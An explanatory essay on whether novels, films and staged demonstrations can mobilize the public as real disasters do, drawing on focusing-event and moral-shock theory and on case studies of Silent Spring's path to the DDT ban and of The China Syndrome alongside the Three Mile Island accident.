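# Fiction and dramatized catastrophe as substitutes for real disasters in mobilizing the public

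## What a focusing event is and what a fictional one would have to do

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time and that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Political scientists have applied the term to oil spills, earthquakes, plane crashes, school shootings and terrorist attacks. A standard example is the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for years but passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

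Some dangers have never produced a focusing event. There has been no nuclear war between great powers, for example, and no AI catastrophe. People who fear such a disaster often hope that a film or a public demonstration will mobilize the public as the disaster would, without the deaths. A surrogate focusing event is a fictional work, exercise or staged demonstration that people expect to do what a real focusing event does. The best-known candidate is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Judging whether surrogates work also requires looking at real disasters, which change policy less often than their reputation suggests.

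### Kingdon's idea and Birkland's narrower one

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, in a book on why the American government takes up some problems and not others. He had interviewed people who worked on health care and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that experts and advocates have worked out, and the political climate, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Policy can change during a policy window, a short period when attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

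Bad statistics can open a policy window, but Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push". *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the three kinds of push he identified: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Kingdon thought that symbols don't start much by themselves, but catch on because they capture something people already vaguely sense.

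Thomas Birkland, whose work later students of disaster politics mostly follow, narrowed the idea. His 1997 definition covers sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, concentrate that harm on a place or a community of interest, and become known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition in full. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much an event will matter until its effects have played out. In his own research, he looked for those effects over the two years after an event.

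Birkland would now drop symbols and personal experiences from the definition. He also excludes anything that the main players in a policy field can plan in advance for their own advantage, such as a protest rally. By that standard, no film, exercise or demonstration is a focusing event. The online note *Focussing Events* uses the term more loosely and includes a book or film that "everyone" is talking about. Kingdon's scheme also allows for fiction, but only as a symbol. His remarks on symbols imply that a film should have the most effect where people are already uneasy and little effect elsewhere.

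### How an event works

The process begins with sudden attention. Because the news reaches everyone at once, officials and industries have no time to settle the matter quietly among themselves. A danger that builds over weeks doesn't draw this sudden attention, which is one reason DeLeo and colleagues consider COVID-19 an imperfect focusing event.

Visible harm sustains public attention. Vivid pictures and sympathetic victims make a story hard for news organizations to ignore, especially when the damage is all in one place. Plane crashes become focusing events even though car accidents kill more people, because car accidents kill only a few at a time on many different roads. The setting also matters. Birkland argues that the Alaskan spill shocked people partly because the oil lay on birds and beaches in what they thought of as pristine wilderness. The same oil would have been less shocking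 in an industrial harbor that was already polluted.

A harmful event becomes political only when somebody presents it as a policy failure. Advocates usually do this by pairing the event with a remedy they already favor, arguing that if the government had adopted it, the event would not have happened or would have hurt fewer people. Groups then mobilize around the argument. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental organizations testified before congressional committees more often and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general.

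By this point a window for policy change may be open, and both sides know it will not stay open long. Advocates of change hurry, while their opponents need only delay until the alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become plain. Speed favors whoever already has a proposal written. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act more than a year before the government set up a commission to investigate what had gone wrong. Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

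Sometimes officials also learn from an event, meaning they find out why existing rules failed and change them accordingly. A new law does not prove that they learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programs, without any close look at whether those programs work.

### Events that change nothing

Birkland has since called his own early theory "rather mechanistic". It held, roughly, that something terrible happens, people see the cause, and policymakers fix it. He now thinks he was wrong to assume that more attention makes a problem clearer, and he writes that an event doesn't guarantee any change. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and a shortage of money for violence prevention. Congress enacted harsher penalties for school shooters and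 more funding for school security, which were among the few things it could easily legislate on.

The widest test had a similar result. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries whose governments had scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of floods, storms and other natural hazards in the earlier period, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-term average. If disasters drive reform, the countries with unusually bad years should have improved more, but the relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard.

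Self-assigned scores are a soft measure, and floods and storms recur in many of these countries, so we can infer little from the result about a catastrophe without precedent. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that a disaster would have succeeded where a film failed. An event's effect seems to depend on conditions already in place. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes Birkland's earlier findings that the same event can have different effects depending on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. These conditions apply to fictional disasters as much as to real ones such as oil spills.

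### Moral shock

Kingdon and Birkland were mainly interested in governments. The sociologist James Jasper coined the term moral shock in the 1990s to explain how an event brings individuals into a movement. A moral shock is an event or piece of news that outrages people enough to make them join a cause without having been recruited. Most theories of the time held that people enter movements through friends or through organizations they already belong to, and Jasper wanted to account for those who join without such ties. In his view, the shock must both outrage people and give them some understanding of what is wrong and who is responsible.

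A documentary or a photograph can deliver a moral shock, so the concept accommodates surrogates more easily than Birkland's definition does. According to *Moral Shock*, a philosophical paper, people are shocked when they are emotionally unprepared for something bewildering, even if they fully expected it. That would explain how a film about nuclear war could shake viewers who had known for decades what the weapons do. It is less clear how often shock leads people to join a movement. In *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, Wrenn (2013) reviewed research on the animal rights movement, which has relied heavily on images of suffering, and noted that the method's effectiveness is disputed.

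### Pseudo-events

In the early 1960s, the historian Daniel Boorstin introduced a more skeptical term, "pseudo-event", for something people plan mainly so that the media will report it. The Monkey Cage (2007), a political science blog, lists his four marks of a pseudo-event: someone has planned or incited it; its immediate purpose is to be reported or reproduced; its relation to the underlying reality is ambiguous; and it is usually meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Boorstin's example was a hotel's thirtieth-anniversary celebration, which helps make the hotel a distinguished institution by presenting it as one.

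Boorstin distinguished pseudo-events from propaganda. As Chris Yogerst explains in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called propaganda "an appealing falsehood" and a pseudo-event "an ambiguous truth". A staged demonstration of a danger fits this description closely, because what it shows may really have happened while its relevance outside the demonstration remains open to argument. Feature films fit less well, since their makers want an audience and not only press coverage, though the publicity campaign around a film often qualifies.

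Boorstin's idea also helps in weighing evidence. If organizers design an event to get reported, many newspaper articles about it show that they succeeded, but not that readers changed their minds.

### What fiction lacks and what it has

A fictional disaster lacks several parts of the process described above. It has no real victims, so there are no survivors or bereaved families to testify before a legislature and keep attention on the issue. No actual company or agency has done the harm, so people have no culprit to direct their outrage at. Nobody opens an official inquiry into a fictional accident, so nobody gains the power to demand documents, and there is no report with recommendations that a minister has to answer. Courts award no damages, and insurers and manufacturers face no new costs that would make them want safer practice.

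The largest gap between a fictional accident and a real one is that the real one proves at least that such an accident can happen. A film doesn't prove this, so an opponent can dismiss it as a story. Demonstrations fall somewhere in between. A successful one proves that something is possible under the conditions of the test, but people can still dispute whether those conditions resemble ordinary life.

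But makers of fiction also have advantages. They can release a film while a bill is pending or a treaty is under negotiation. They can write a plot in which one particular failure clearly causes the catastrophe, whereas the Columbine shootings left Americans with half a dozen rival explanations. They can also let the audience get to know the characters before the harm begins, which news reports rarely do because they usually introduce victims after they are dead.

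### Five outcomes and two tests

A claim that a film "woke people up" may refer to any of five outcomes.

- **Salience** is how much an issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they think should be done about it. Researchers measure it by asking people to name the most important problems, or by counting news stories and searches.
- **Attitudes** are what people believe about the danger and which policies they support.
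- **Individual action** covers what people do: writing to a representative, giving money, going to a meeting.
- **Lasting organization** means groups with members, staff and funds that still exist when the publicity is over.
- **Policy** means laws, treaties, budgets and official decisions.

An issue that gets the public's attention may not get the government's, and one that reaches the government's agenda may never become law. Signé cites research on social media and Congress which found that public attention to AI influenced legislators when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner observe that media scholars have mostly studied the public's agenda and policy scholars the government's, with too little exchange between them.

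Two tests apply to each outcome: whether the effect lasted, and whether the change would have happened anyway. A survey on the morning after a broadcast cannot detect decay, the shrinking of a measured effect in the days, weeks or months after exposure. As for the second test, 63 countries in the 85-country comparison reported better disaster policies over the period. A researcher who had looked only at the countries with unusually severe disasters might well have found improvement and credited the disasters with it.

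The simplest way to measure a film's effect on viewers is to survey them with the same questions before and after the broadcast. Other events in between can also change their answers, so researchers add a control group of people who answer the same questions but did not see the film. If people choose whether to watch, the two groups may differ from the start, because worried people are more likely to tune in. Researchers can remove that problem by choosing at random who sees the film.

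Suppose 400 people rate their worry about some danger from 0 to 10, and a randomly chosen half then watches a film. Both halves average 5.0 beforehand. Afterwards, the viewers average 6.0, while the others have risen to 5.4 because the danger was in the news that week. If only the viewers were surveyed, the film would appear to have raised worry by a full point. The control group shows that 0.4 of that rise would have happened anyway, so the film's effect is 0.6 points.

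Whether that is a lot depends on how much people's answers normally vary, which is measured by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points here, the film had an effect of 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 means that the average viewer is now more worried than about 62 percent of the people who did not watch, up from 50 percent. If the viewers average 5.6 a month later and the others are still at 5.4, the effect has fallen to 0.1 standard deviations, a third of its original size.

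Researchers cannot randomly assign films to legislatures or social movements, so evidence about a film's effects on organization and policy has to come from dated records. Those records can show when someone drafted the bill, whether membership was already growing before the premiere, and what reasons officials wrote down at the time, rather than what they recalled in interviews decades later.

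## Silent Spring and the environmental movement, 1962 to 1972

*Silent Spring* (1962), by the marine biologist Rachel Carson, is a nonfiction book about the damage that pesticides do to wildlife and might do to people. Much of it concerns DDT, an insecticide that Americans had sprayed on crops, forests and gardens since the 1940s. The book opens with a few pages of fiction about a poisoned town. Within a year of publication, the president's science advisers had called for an end to the use of the most persistent pesticides, and within ten years the government had banned nearly all uses of DDT. Many people also credit Carson with starting the environmental movement. If the fictional town contributed much to any of this, it is a strong precedent for an invented disaster mobilizing the public in place of a real one.

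### The fable and the rest of the book

The first chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", describes an American town among farms, orchards and trout streams, famous for its birds. Then a blight arrives. Cattle and sheep sicken, hens sit on eggs that never hatch, and doctors see illnesses they can't explain. Children fall ill at play and die within hours. Spring comes without birdsong, there are no bees in the apple blossom, and all the fish are dead. The only clue is a white powder in the gutters, which fell like snow weeks earlier. Carson writes that the townspeople, not an enemy, "had done it themselves".

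Carson then tells readers that the town in the fable does not exist. In the closing lines, which TeachRock's *Handout 1* reprints for schools, she adds that she knows of no community that has suffered everything in the story. But each of the disasters had happened somewhere, and many real places had suffered several of them. Pesticide damage was scattered over many places and years, so there was no single event for the whole country to hear about until the fable put the damage into one town and one spring.

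Very little of *Silent Spring* is fiction. The opening fable has 11 paragraphs, and the second chapter begins on page 5. The text runs to about 300 pages, followed by some 55 pages of sources. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007) report in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* that Carson wrote the fable to draw in general readers, who she feared would be put off by the science in the next chapter. The rest of the book is argument and documented cases. *Reading Rachel Carson*, in The New Atlantis, points out that none of the research was her own. She had compiled more than ten years of other people's investigations.

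The cases Carson described mostly proved accurate when others checked them. In 1964 a reviewer, Davis, went through 23 of her most striking examples and judged the facts "essentially correct", though he thought she chose them very selectively and sometimes interpreted them loosely. *Popular Mechanics* looked into a poisoning she had described around Sheldon and Donovan, Illinois. The magazine confirmed her account and added worse details, according to *Silent Spring in Popular Culture*, an article on the environmental history website Environment & Society Portal.

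### From the magazine to the White House

*The New Yorker* printed the first of three installments on 16 June 1962, beginning with the fable. Readers sent many letters to the magazine and to the Department of Agriculture. According to American Experience's television documentary *Rachel Carson*, a department spokesman said that most expressed "horror and amazement" that anyone could legally use such poisons. On 29 August, before the book was in the shops, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he had considered having government agencies look into the long-term effects of DDT. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that they were already doing so, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book".

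*Silent Spring* came out on 27 September 1962. Bill Moyers Journal's *Rachel Carson* gives advance sales of 40,000 copies, plus another 150,000 for the Book-of-the-Month Club, a mail-order service that chose a title for its members. According to American Experience, the book sold 65,000 copies in its first two weeks.

The chemical industry had already begun to fight back. Velsicol, which made the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, threatened *The New Yorker* with a lawsuit and hinted to Carson's publisher that she might be part of a communist plot to cut the West's food supply. In October, Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of the fable in which a ban on pesticides brings famine and disease. The manufacturers' trade association hired a public relations firm and warned editors that favorable reviews might cost them advertising. Krupke and colleagues put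 the association's spending at more than $250,000, while *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, also on the Environment & Society Portal, gives $25,000.

Monsanto's parody shows that both sides of a dispute can invent a catastrophe. Its weakness was that it described the results of a total ban, which Carson had never proposed. Much of the press nevertheless sided with the industry. *Time*, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and other publications reviewed *Silent Spring* unfavorably, and critics commonly called it emotional and one-sided. *Time*'s article *Pesticides* opened by retelling the fable as Carson's picture of the future, without her explanation that the harms in it had already occurred.

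Television brought Carson's argument to people who had not read her book. On 3 April 1963, CBS aired "The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson", an hour-long episode of *CBS Reports*. Three of the five sponsors had withdrawn in the preceding days. Between 10 and 15 million people watched. The industry's spokesman, Robert White-Stevens, wore a white laboratory coat and warned that following Carson would return humanity to the Dark Ages. Carson, who was dying of cancer and wore a wig to hide the effects of treatment, spoke calmly about what scientists did not yet know. *Silent Spring on Television*, from the same portal, describes White-Stevens as the one who came across as extreme. The next day, Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution, including federal regulation of pesticides.

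President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee released *Use of Pesticides* on 15 May 1963. The committee accepted that farmers and health officials had to go on using pesticides, but it found that officials had set some safety limits on inadequate evidence. It also described a loophole that let manufacturers sell products the Department of Agriculture had refused to register. A manufacturer could demand registration "under protest", and the label would not tell buyers about the refusal. On chemicals such as DDT, which stay toxic in soil for years, the committee went as far as Carson did, writing that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal."

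Only eleven months had passed since the first installment. Few real disasters have led to an official finding much faster. Both Kennedy and his advisers named the book, so its effect on the government's agenda is about as well documented as such effects ever are.

*Silent Spring*'s effect on public opinion is harder to establish. The committee wrote that people were "generally unaware" of the toxicity of pesticides before the book, but it relied on published material and its members' experience. The Entomological Society of America, the professional body for insect scientists, ran surveys in 1962 and 1963 and found that the controversy had caused "no statistical change" in what the public thought about the need for insect control or the use of insecticides. The society wanted that result, and its surveys also measured whether people wanted pests controlled, which someone alarmed by Carson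 could still want. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat sales and angry letters as proof that the wider public had changed its mind.

### From the report to the ban

New rules came slowly. *The US Federal Government Responds*, another Environment & Society Portal article, explains that federal law before 1962 mainly protected buyers from pesticides that didn't work. After the controversy, Congress required labels to take account of safety, but DDT stayed on sale.

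The pressure to remove DDT came from a small group on Long Island, New York, who sued to stop local spraying in Suffolk County. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) article *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*, they showed that ospreys there were failing to breed and that the unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. The group founded EDF in 1967 and campaigned against DDT in other states and then in Washington. In 1969 a federal commission recommended that the country stop using DDT within two years, except where human health and welfare required it. In 1970 President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture, an agency with close ties to farmers and chemical companies.

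Even the new EPA needed pushing to ban DDT. In the last stage of what Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) calls a "10-year battle", the agency issued notices canceling all remaining registrations of DDT but refused to suspend its use during the hearings. EDF went to court, and the judges told the agency to reconsider, but it refused again. After the hearings, the examiner recommended dropping all the cancellations. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him and ordered the ban on 14 June 1972. Manufacturers sued and lost their appeal in December 1973.

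The ban also ended less DDT use than its fame suggests, because use had already fallen sharply. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), American use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before Carson's book, and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971. The agency attributed the decline to insects' growing resistance, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions since 1969. The order exempted public health, quarantine and a few minor crop uses, and companies could still export the chemical.

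It is therefore unclear what would have happened without *Silent Spring*. The historian John Perkins, whom Krupke and colleagues cite, argues that insect science would have changed anyway, because spraying was breeding resistant pests and killing the insects that ate them. The share of articles about chemical control in the field's main applied journal fell from 35.2 percent in 1962 to 19.1 percent in 1982 and 2.7 percent in 2002, though part of the later decline occurred because a separate publication for test results opened in 1976. Farmers would probably have stopped using much of their DDT for practical reasons, but it is less likely that they would have demanded a ban.

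### Whether the book began the movement

The historian Douglas Brinkley writes that "It was Rachel Carson, full stop" who sparked the revolution. The New York Review of Books is more cautious, saying that her book probably did more than any other single publication or event to set off the movement. In *Beginnings*, the literary critic Greg Garrard calls it "generally agreed" that modern environmentalism begins with the book's opening fable.

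Historians disagree about whether *Silent Spring* started the environmental movement. In *The Myth of Silent Spring*, Chad Montrie argues that the movement began well before 1962 and that working-class, minority and immigrant communities did much of the early work (Webster 2018, *Prof. Chad Montrie Challenges "The Myth of Silent Spring" in New Book*). The New Republic's *The Problem With Silent Spring Environmentalism*, a hostile review of Brinkley's history, sides with Montrie and criticizes Brinkley for never mentioning him. Opposition to DDT also predated the book. Marjorie Spock, a Long Island resident, had already brought the first lawsuit to stop DDT spraying on environmental grounds. Established conservation groups were worried too. In a broadcast roundtable on *Silent Spring*, a speaker for the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, said that Carson had "dramatized"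 something they had considered vital all along.

Her readers had also lived through several real alarms. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, federal officials announced they had found a weedkiller in cranberries. Grocers took the berries off their shelves, and the scare threatened a $50 million crop. Politicians responded mainly by reassuring people. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, made a toast with cranberry juice, and his rival Richard Nixon ate four helpings of the berries.

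Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had made a more lasting impression on the public. Researchers in St. Louis were collecting baby teeth by the hundreds of thousands and finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in them. Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* notes that strontium-90 is the first pollutant Carson names. People who knew about fallout already understood how an invisible poison could drift down from the sky, enter the food supply and lodge in a child's bones, so Carson had little need to explain the white powder in her fable.

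Kennedy opened his news conference of 1 August 1962 with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. This was about midway between the first installment of *Silent Spring* and its publication as a book. The United States had kept the drug off the market, but many American patients had received it in trials. *The Fallout of Silent Spring*, lecture notes by the environmental historian Cronon, connects the scandal with a growing fear of invisible harms from modern science. Congress passed a stricter drug law that October, helped by a reform bill that was already before it. In the summer of 1962, Carson's cause did not have identifiable victims or a pending proposal to the same degree as the thalidomide disaster.

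All this fits Kingdon's view of symbols, since many of Carson's readers were already uneasy. But the book may still have been necessary, because three years after the widely reported scare over contaminated cranberries, Kennedy's advisers still thought the public knew little about pesticides.

The later disasters mattered more to the environmental movement than to the pesticide debate. In 1969 an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, and the polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. An earlier fire on the river, in 1952, did more damage but did not become a national scandal. By 1969 many more Americans found a burning river intolerable, partly because of Carson. But her book was about pesticides, and it could not alone have brought oil spills or industrial waste in rivers to national attention.

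Teach-ins and rallies took place across the country on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, with over 12,000 events and 35,000 speakers according to the history website Bunk. Congress took the day off, and two-thirds of its members spoke somewhere. The national staff was a handful of young activists without the backing of any large environmental group. The historian Adam Rome considers Earth Day the point at which a movement formed. In *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, he traces five groups whose concern had grown through the 1950s and 1960s: liberal Democrats, scientists, middle-class women, young critics of American institutions, and conservationists. They did not become a concerted force until Earth Day brought them together. Students also carried over habits from other protests. The title of Rome's *Give Earth a Chance* (2003) comes from buttons that Michigan students sold in 1969, which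 adapted the antiwar slogan "Give Peace a Chance".

Ruckelshaus, who signed the DDT order, thought historians had the whole story wrong and said it should center on the campaign for sewage treatment under presidents Johnson and Nixon. His position as a government official may have biased him toward crediting governments, but his complaint is useful because it separates the movement's causes. The written record ties *Silent Spring* closely to the politics of pesticides. Ribicoff greeted Carson at his hearings as "the lady who started all this", and for pesticides that is nearly right. The connection is much looser for clean air, sewage and burning rivers, where Rome's account of several strands joining in 1970 explains more.

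### Fable, evidence, author or remedy

In 1964 the biologist Robert Rudd published *Pesticides and the Living Landscape*, which reached the same conclusions as *Silent Spring* but was written for a scientific audience. The companies that had spent heavily to oppose Carson largely ignored him. This suggests that sound evidence alone would not have put pesticides on television, though the comparison is imperfect because his conclusions were no longer news by then.

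Carson's reputation gave her opportunities to publish that Rudd did not have. *The Sea Around Us*, her 1951 book about the oceans, had been serialized in the *New Yorker*, become a bestseller and won the National Book Award. In 1945, when few people knew her name, she had tried without success to interest *Reader's Digest* in the dangers of DDT. In 1962 the *New Yorker* serialized *Silent Spring* in three issues. The scientific evidence had also grown in those 17 years, so her fame cannot explain the whole difference.

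The fable that opens Silent Spring gave readers a memorable picture, but it was also easy for opponents to attack. Carson's biographer Linda Lear writes that it caused more controversy than almost any other part of the book. William Darby, a biochemist who wrote one of the harshest reviews, denounced it as "dramatic" and used it to question her credentials. Such criticism might have discredited a purely fictional book. Carson could point to the documented cases in the rest of hers, and the president's committee also found pesticide residues in rivers, in fish far out at sea and in human fat. The fable probably helped to win attention, but the documented cases sustained that attention through an official investigation. Nobody tested the book on readers with and without the fable, so the size of its contribution is a guess.

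Carson asked the Senate for strict control of aerial spraying and the gradual elimination of persistent chemicals, not for Americans to give up pesticides. Farmers had substitutes for many of these chemicals. Garb, in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring*, argues that *Silent Spring* succeeded partly because Carson played down its political implications. She discussed one suspected carcinogen at length without naming the product. A legislator could agree with her without attacking the chemical industry or modern farming as a whole.

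That modesty limited what the book achieved. According to the history magazine Origins, the argument after the book turned from whether pesticides were safe to which ones were. Regulators banned DDT but approved others, and Americans' pesticide use rose from 196 million pounds in 1960 to 631 million in 1981, by the magazine's figures. The first figure is probably incomplete, since Kennedy's advisers estimated 350 million pounds of insecticide alone for 1962, but there is little doubt that use rose. *The CBS Report That Helped 'Silent Spring' Be Heard* (Weeks, 2007) cites Diana Post of the Rachel Carson Council, a group founded by Carson's friends, who said use was still higher than when the book appeared.

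### The ten years between book and ban

A substitute event on the model of *Silent Spring* would bring a danger to a president's attention within weeks and lead to an official report within a year, but it would not change the law by itself. Carson died in April 1964, and people who kept filing lawsuits long after the *New Yorker* serial and the CBS broadcast did most of the work that led to the 1972 DDT ban. They could also sue a new agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, which was created partly because of the disasters of 1969 and Earth Day.

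Because the harm was already happening, these campaigners could gather new evidence each breeding season by collecting and analyzing osprey eggs. Most fictional disasters cannot supply such evidence. The ongoing harm also allowed Carson to write a fable in which every detail had a real counterpart, and to follow it with 300 pages of actual cases. An author writing about a catastrophe that has never occurred has no such cases to include.

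The damage was also slow, and much of it was reversible. Fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles remained in the lower 48 states in 1963, and their numbers recovered after the ban. Taking ten years to ban DDT did harm, but the country could withstand it. People who warned about nuclear war could not assume they had as long.

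## The China Syndrome and the accident at Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood thriller about a near-meltdown at a California nuclear plant, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The coincidence made the film famous for seeming to predict the accident, but it also makes the film's influence very hard to measure, because the accident alone could have caused almost everything that changed that spring.

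### The film and the industry's reply

Jane Fonda plays Kimberly Wells, a television reporter who is visiting the fictional Ventana plant when its operators nearly lose control of the reactor. They have misjudged how much water covers the core because a gauge is stuck. Her cameraman secretly films the scene, but their station refuses to broadcast it. Jack Godell, a control room supervisor played by Jack Lemmon, then discovers that a contractor has faked the X-rays of the plant's welds. When the utility ignores him, he takes over the control room at gunpoint and demands to speak on live television, and a police squad shoots him dead. The reactor is damaged but does not melt down. The title comes from an engineers' joke about molten fuel sinking through the earth toward China. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

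Like Carson's poisoned town, Ventana was a composite of real cases. Three engineers who had resigned from General Electric in 1976 to campaign against nuclear power contributed to the film. Gillette (1979), in *N-Plant Gone Haywire*, traced most of the near-accident to a 1970 incident at the Dresden plant near Chicago, where a stuck pen recorder had misled the operators. The shortage of cooling water was based on a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a workman had started with a candle. Gillette thought the film was mostly accurate about what could go wrong but gave viewers no idea how unlikely a serious accident was.

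The industry attacked the film before the public had seen it. *How Did Atom Lobby let 'China Syndrome' Slip by the Censors?*, a column by the consumer advocate and nuclear power opponent Ralph Nader, reports that the industry's trade association sent reviewers letters condemning the film. It also reports that General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a television special that included an interview with Fonda. About a week before the accident, the utility Carolina Power and Light circulated a rebuttal, which The Sun's *Truth Is Stranger* reprints. The utility argued that the operators in the film would not have needed to do anything, because the emergency cooling would have started by itself. Even if the fuel melted its way out of the building, the utility wrote, the result would be "zero deaths, zero injuries" and an expensive cleanup.

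The same memo acknowledged that *The China Syndrome* had given Columbia Pictures its most successful opening on a non-holiday weekend. The film was already a hit before the accident, but TCM's *The China Syndrome* remarks that no one knows how it would have done without the accident. That uncertainty applies to its total takings, which were $51.7 million on a budget of $5.9 million.

### From the screen to the front page

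Early on 28 March, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and worried that the system held too much water when it was actually running low. Their mistakes uncovered the core. The utility had badly misjudged operators in its memo, though it was roughly right about the outcome. Walker (2004) gives the government's early estimates in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors. Someone who had stayed half a mile from the plant for the first five days would have received at most 80 millirems of radiation, against an annual limit of 500. The experts expected less than one additional cancer death among everyone living within 50 miles.

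Nobody knew this at first. For days, officials contradicted one another about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave, and about 144,000 people left, far more than his advice covered.

Reporters who knew little about reactors turned to the film. Mike Gray, one of its screenwriters, later wrote a book about the accident with Ira Rosen. The blog post *Wednesday, March 28* quotes a passage from it in which an editor at a major newspaper asks who has seen *The China Syndrome* and sends the three reporters who raise their hands to Harrisburg. Gray had good reason to like this story, but other coverage also drew on *The China Syndrome*. The Harrisburg *Patriot* printed Gillette's article about the film the morning after the accident. Time's *Three Mile Island* used the plot to explain what a meltdown was, and called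 the real event far more serious than the fictional one. PA Post's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster* recalls that the physicist's line about Pennsylvania resonated in the state.

### The polls before and after

Polls by the *New York Times* and CBS recorded the largest change in opinion. In July 1977, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 21 percent disapproved. On 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident, 46 percent approved and 41 percent disapproved. Approval of a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 percent, and disapproval rose from 33 to 56 percent.

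Some of that shift had probably happened before the film opened. In October 1978, the pollster Louis Harris found 56 percent opposed to a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent in favor, nearly the same as the *Times* and CBS found after the accident. Anyone who compared 1979 only with 1977 would credit the accident or the film with a change that had apparently happened by the previous autumn.

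Harris also asked repeatedly whether people favored building more nuclear plants in the country as a whole. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident. The lead fell to 1 point soon afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. In the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, opponents briefly outnumbered supporters. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, so in nine months they had regained a little less than half of the lead they had lost.

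Public views on the safety of nuclear plants hardly changed between October 1978 and April 1979, according to Harris polls compared in Firebaugh's *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*. The share calling the plants "not so safe" or dangerous rose from 28 to 30 percent. The share calling them "very safe" fell five points, while the share calling them "somewhat safe" rose eight. In May 1979, a Roper poll found that 71 percent opposed permanently closing all nuclear plants and 14 percent supported it.

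The more lasting turn against nuclear power came later. A researcher named Rosa analyzed 26 years of polls and found that opinion was fairly evenly divided after the accident and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. He linked much of that growth to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*.

None of these polls can separate the film's effect from the accident's, because the pollsters took their "before" readings months or years before the premiere and their "after" readings after the accident. Isolating the film's effect would have required surveying people between 16 and 28 March and comparing those who had seen it with those who hadn't. Even that would have been weak evidence, since viewers chose whether to see it. No study appears to have isolated the film's effect, and it is hard to see how one could now.

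### Who protested

Opponents of nuclear power held ten demonstrations around the country on the second weekend after the accident. On 6 May, a rally in Washington drew 65,000 to 75,000 people by Walker's figures and 100,000 by Firebaugh's, more than any earlier American protest against nuclear power. Fonda spoke at the rally. A New York rally that autumn drew 200,000, according to Firebaugh.

These crowds were much larger than earlier ones, but the movement was not new. Ralph Nader had been campaigning on reactor safety since 1972 with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board of the Sierra Club, a large conservation organization, voted for a moratorium on nuclear power in 1974. By 1977 the police had arrested more than 1,400 people for occupying the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The War Resisters League's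 *Classic Revisited* cites those arrests and argues that the film was "hardly the main inspiration" for the protests of 1979, since the accident was a much more vivid warning.

Many of the people who came to Washington were experienced protesters. In a survey of the crowd on 6 May, 67 percent said they had been at least somewhat active in the movement against the Vietnam War. Moral shock may have brought in some of the remaining third, but the figure suggests that the accident mostly brought back people who had protested before. Among the wider public, sympathy for the antinuclear movement had risen by only four percentage points three months after the accident.

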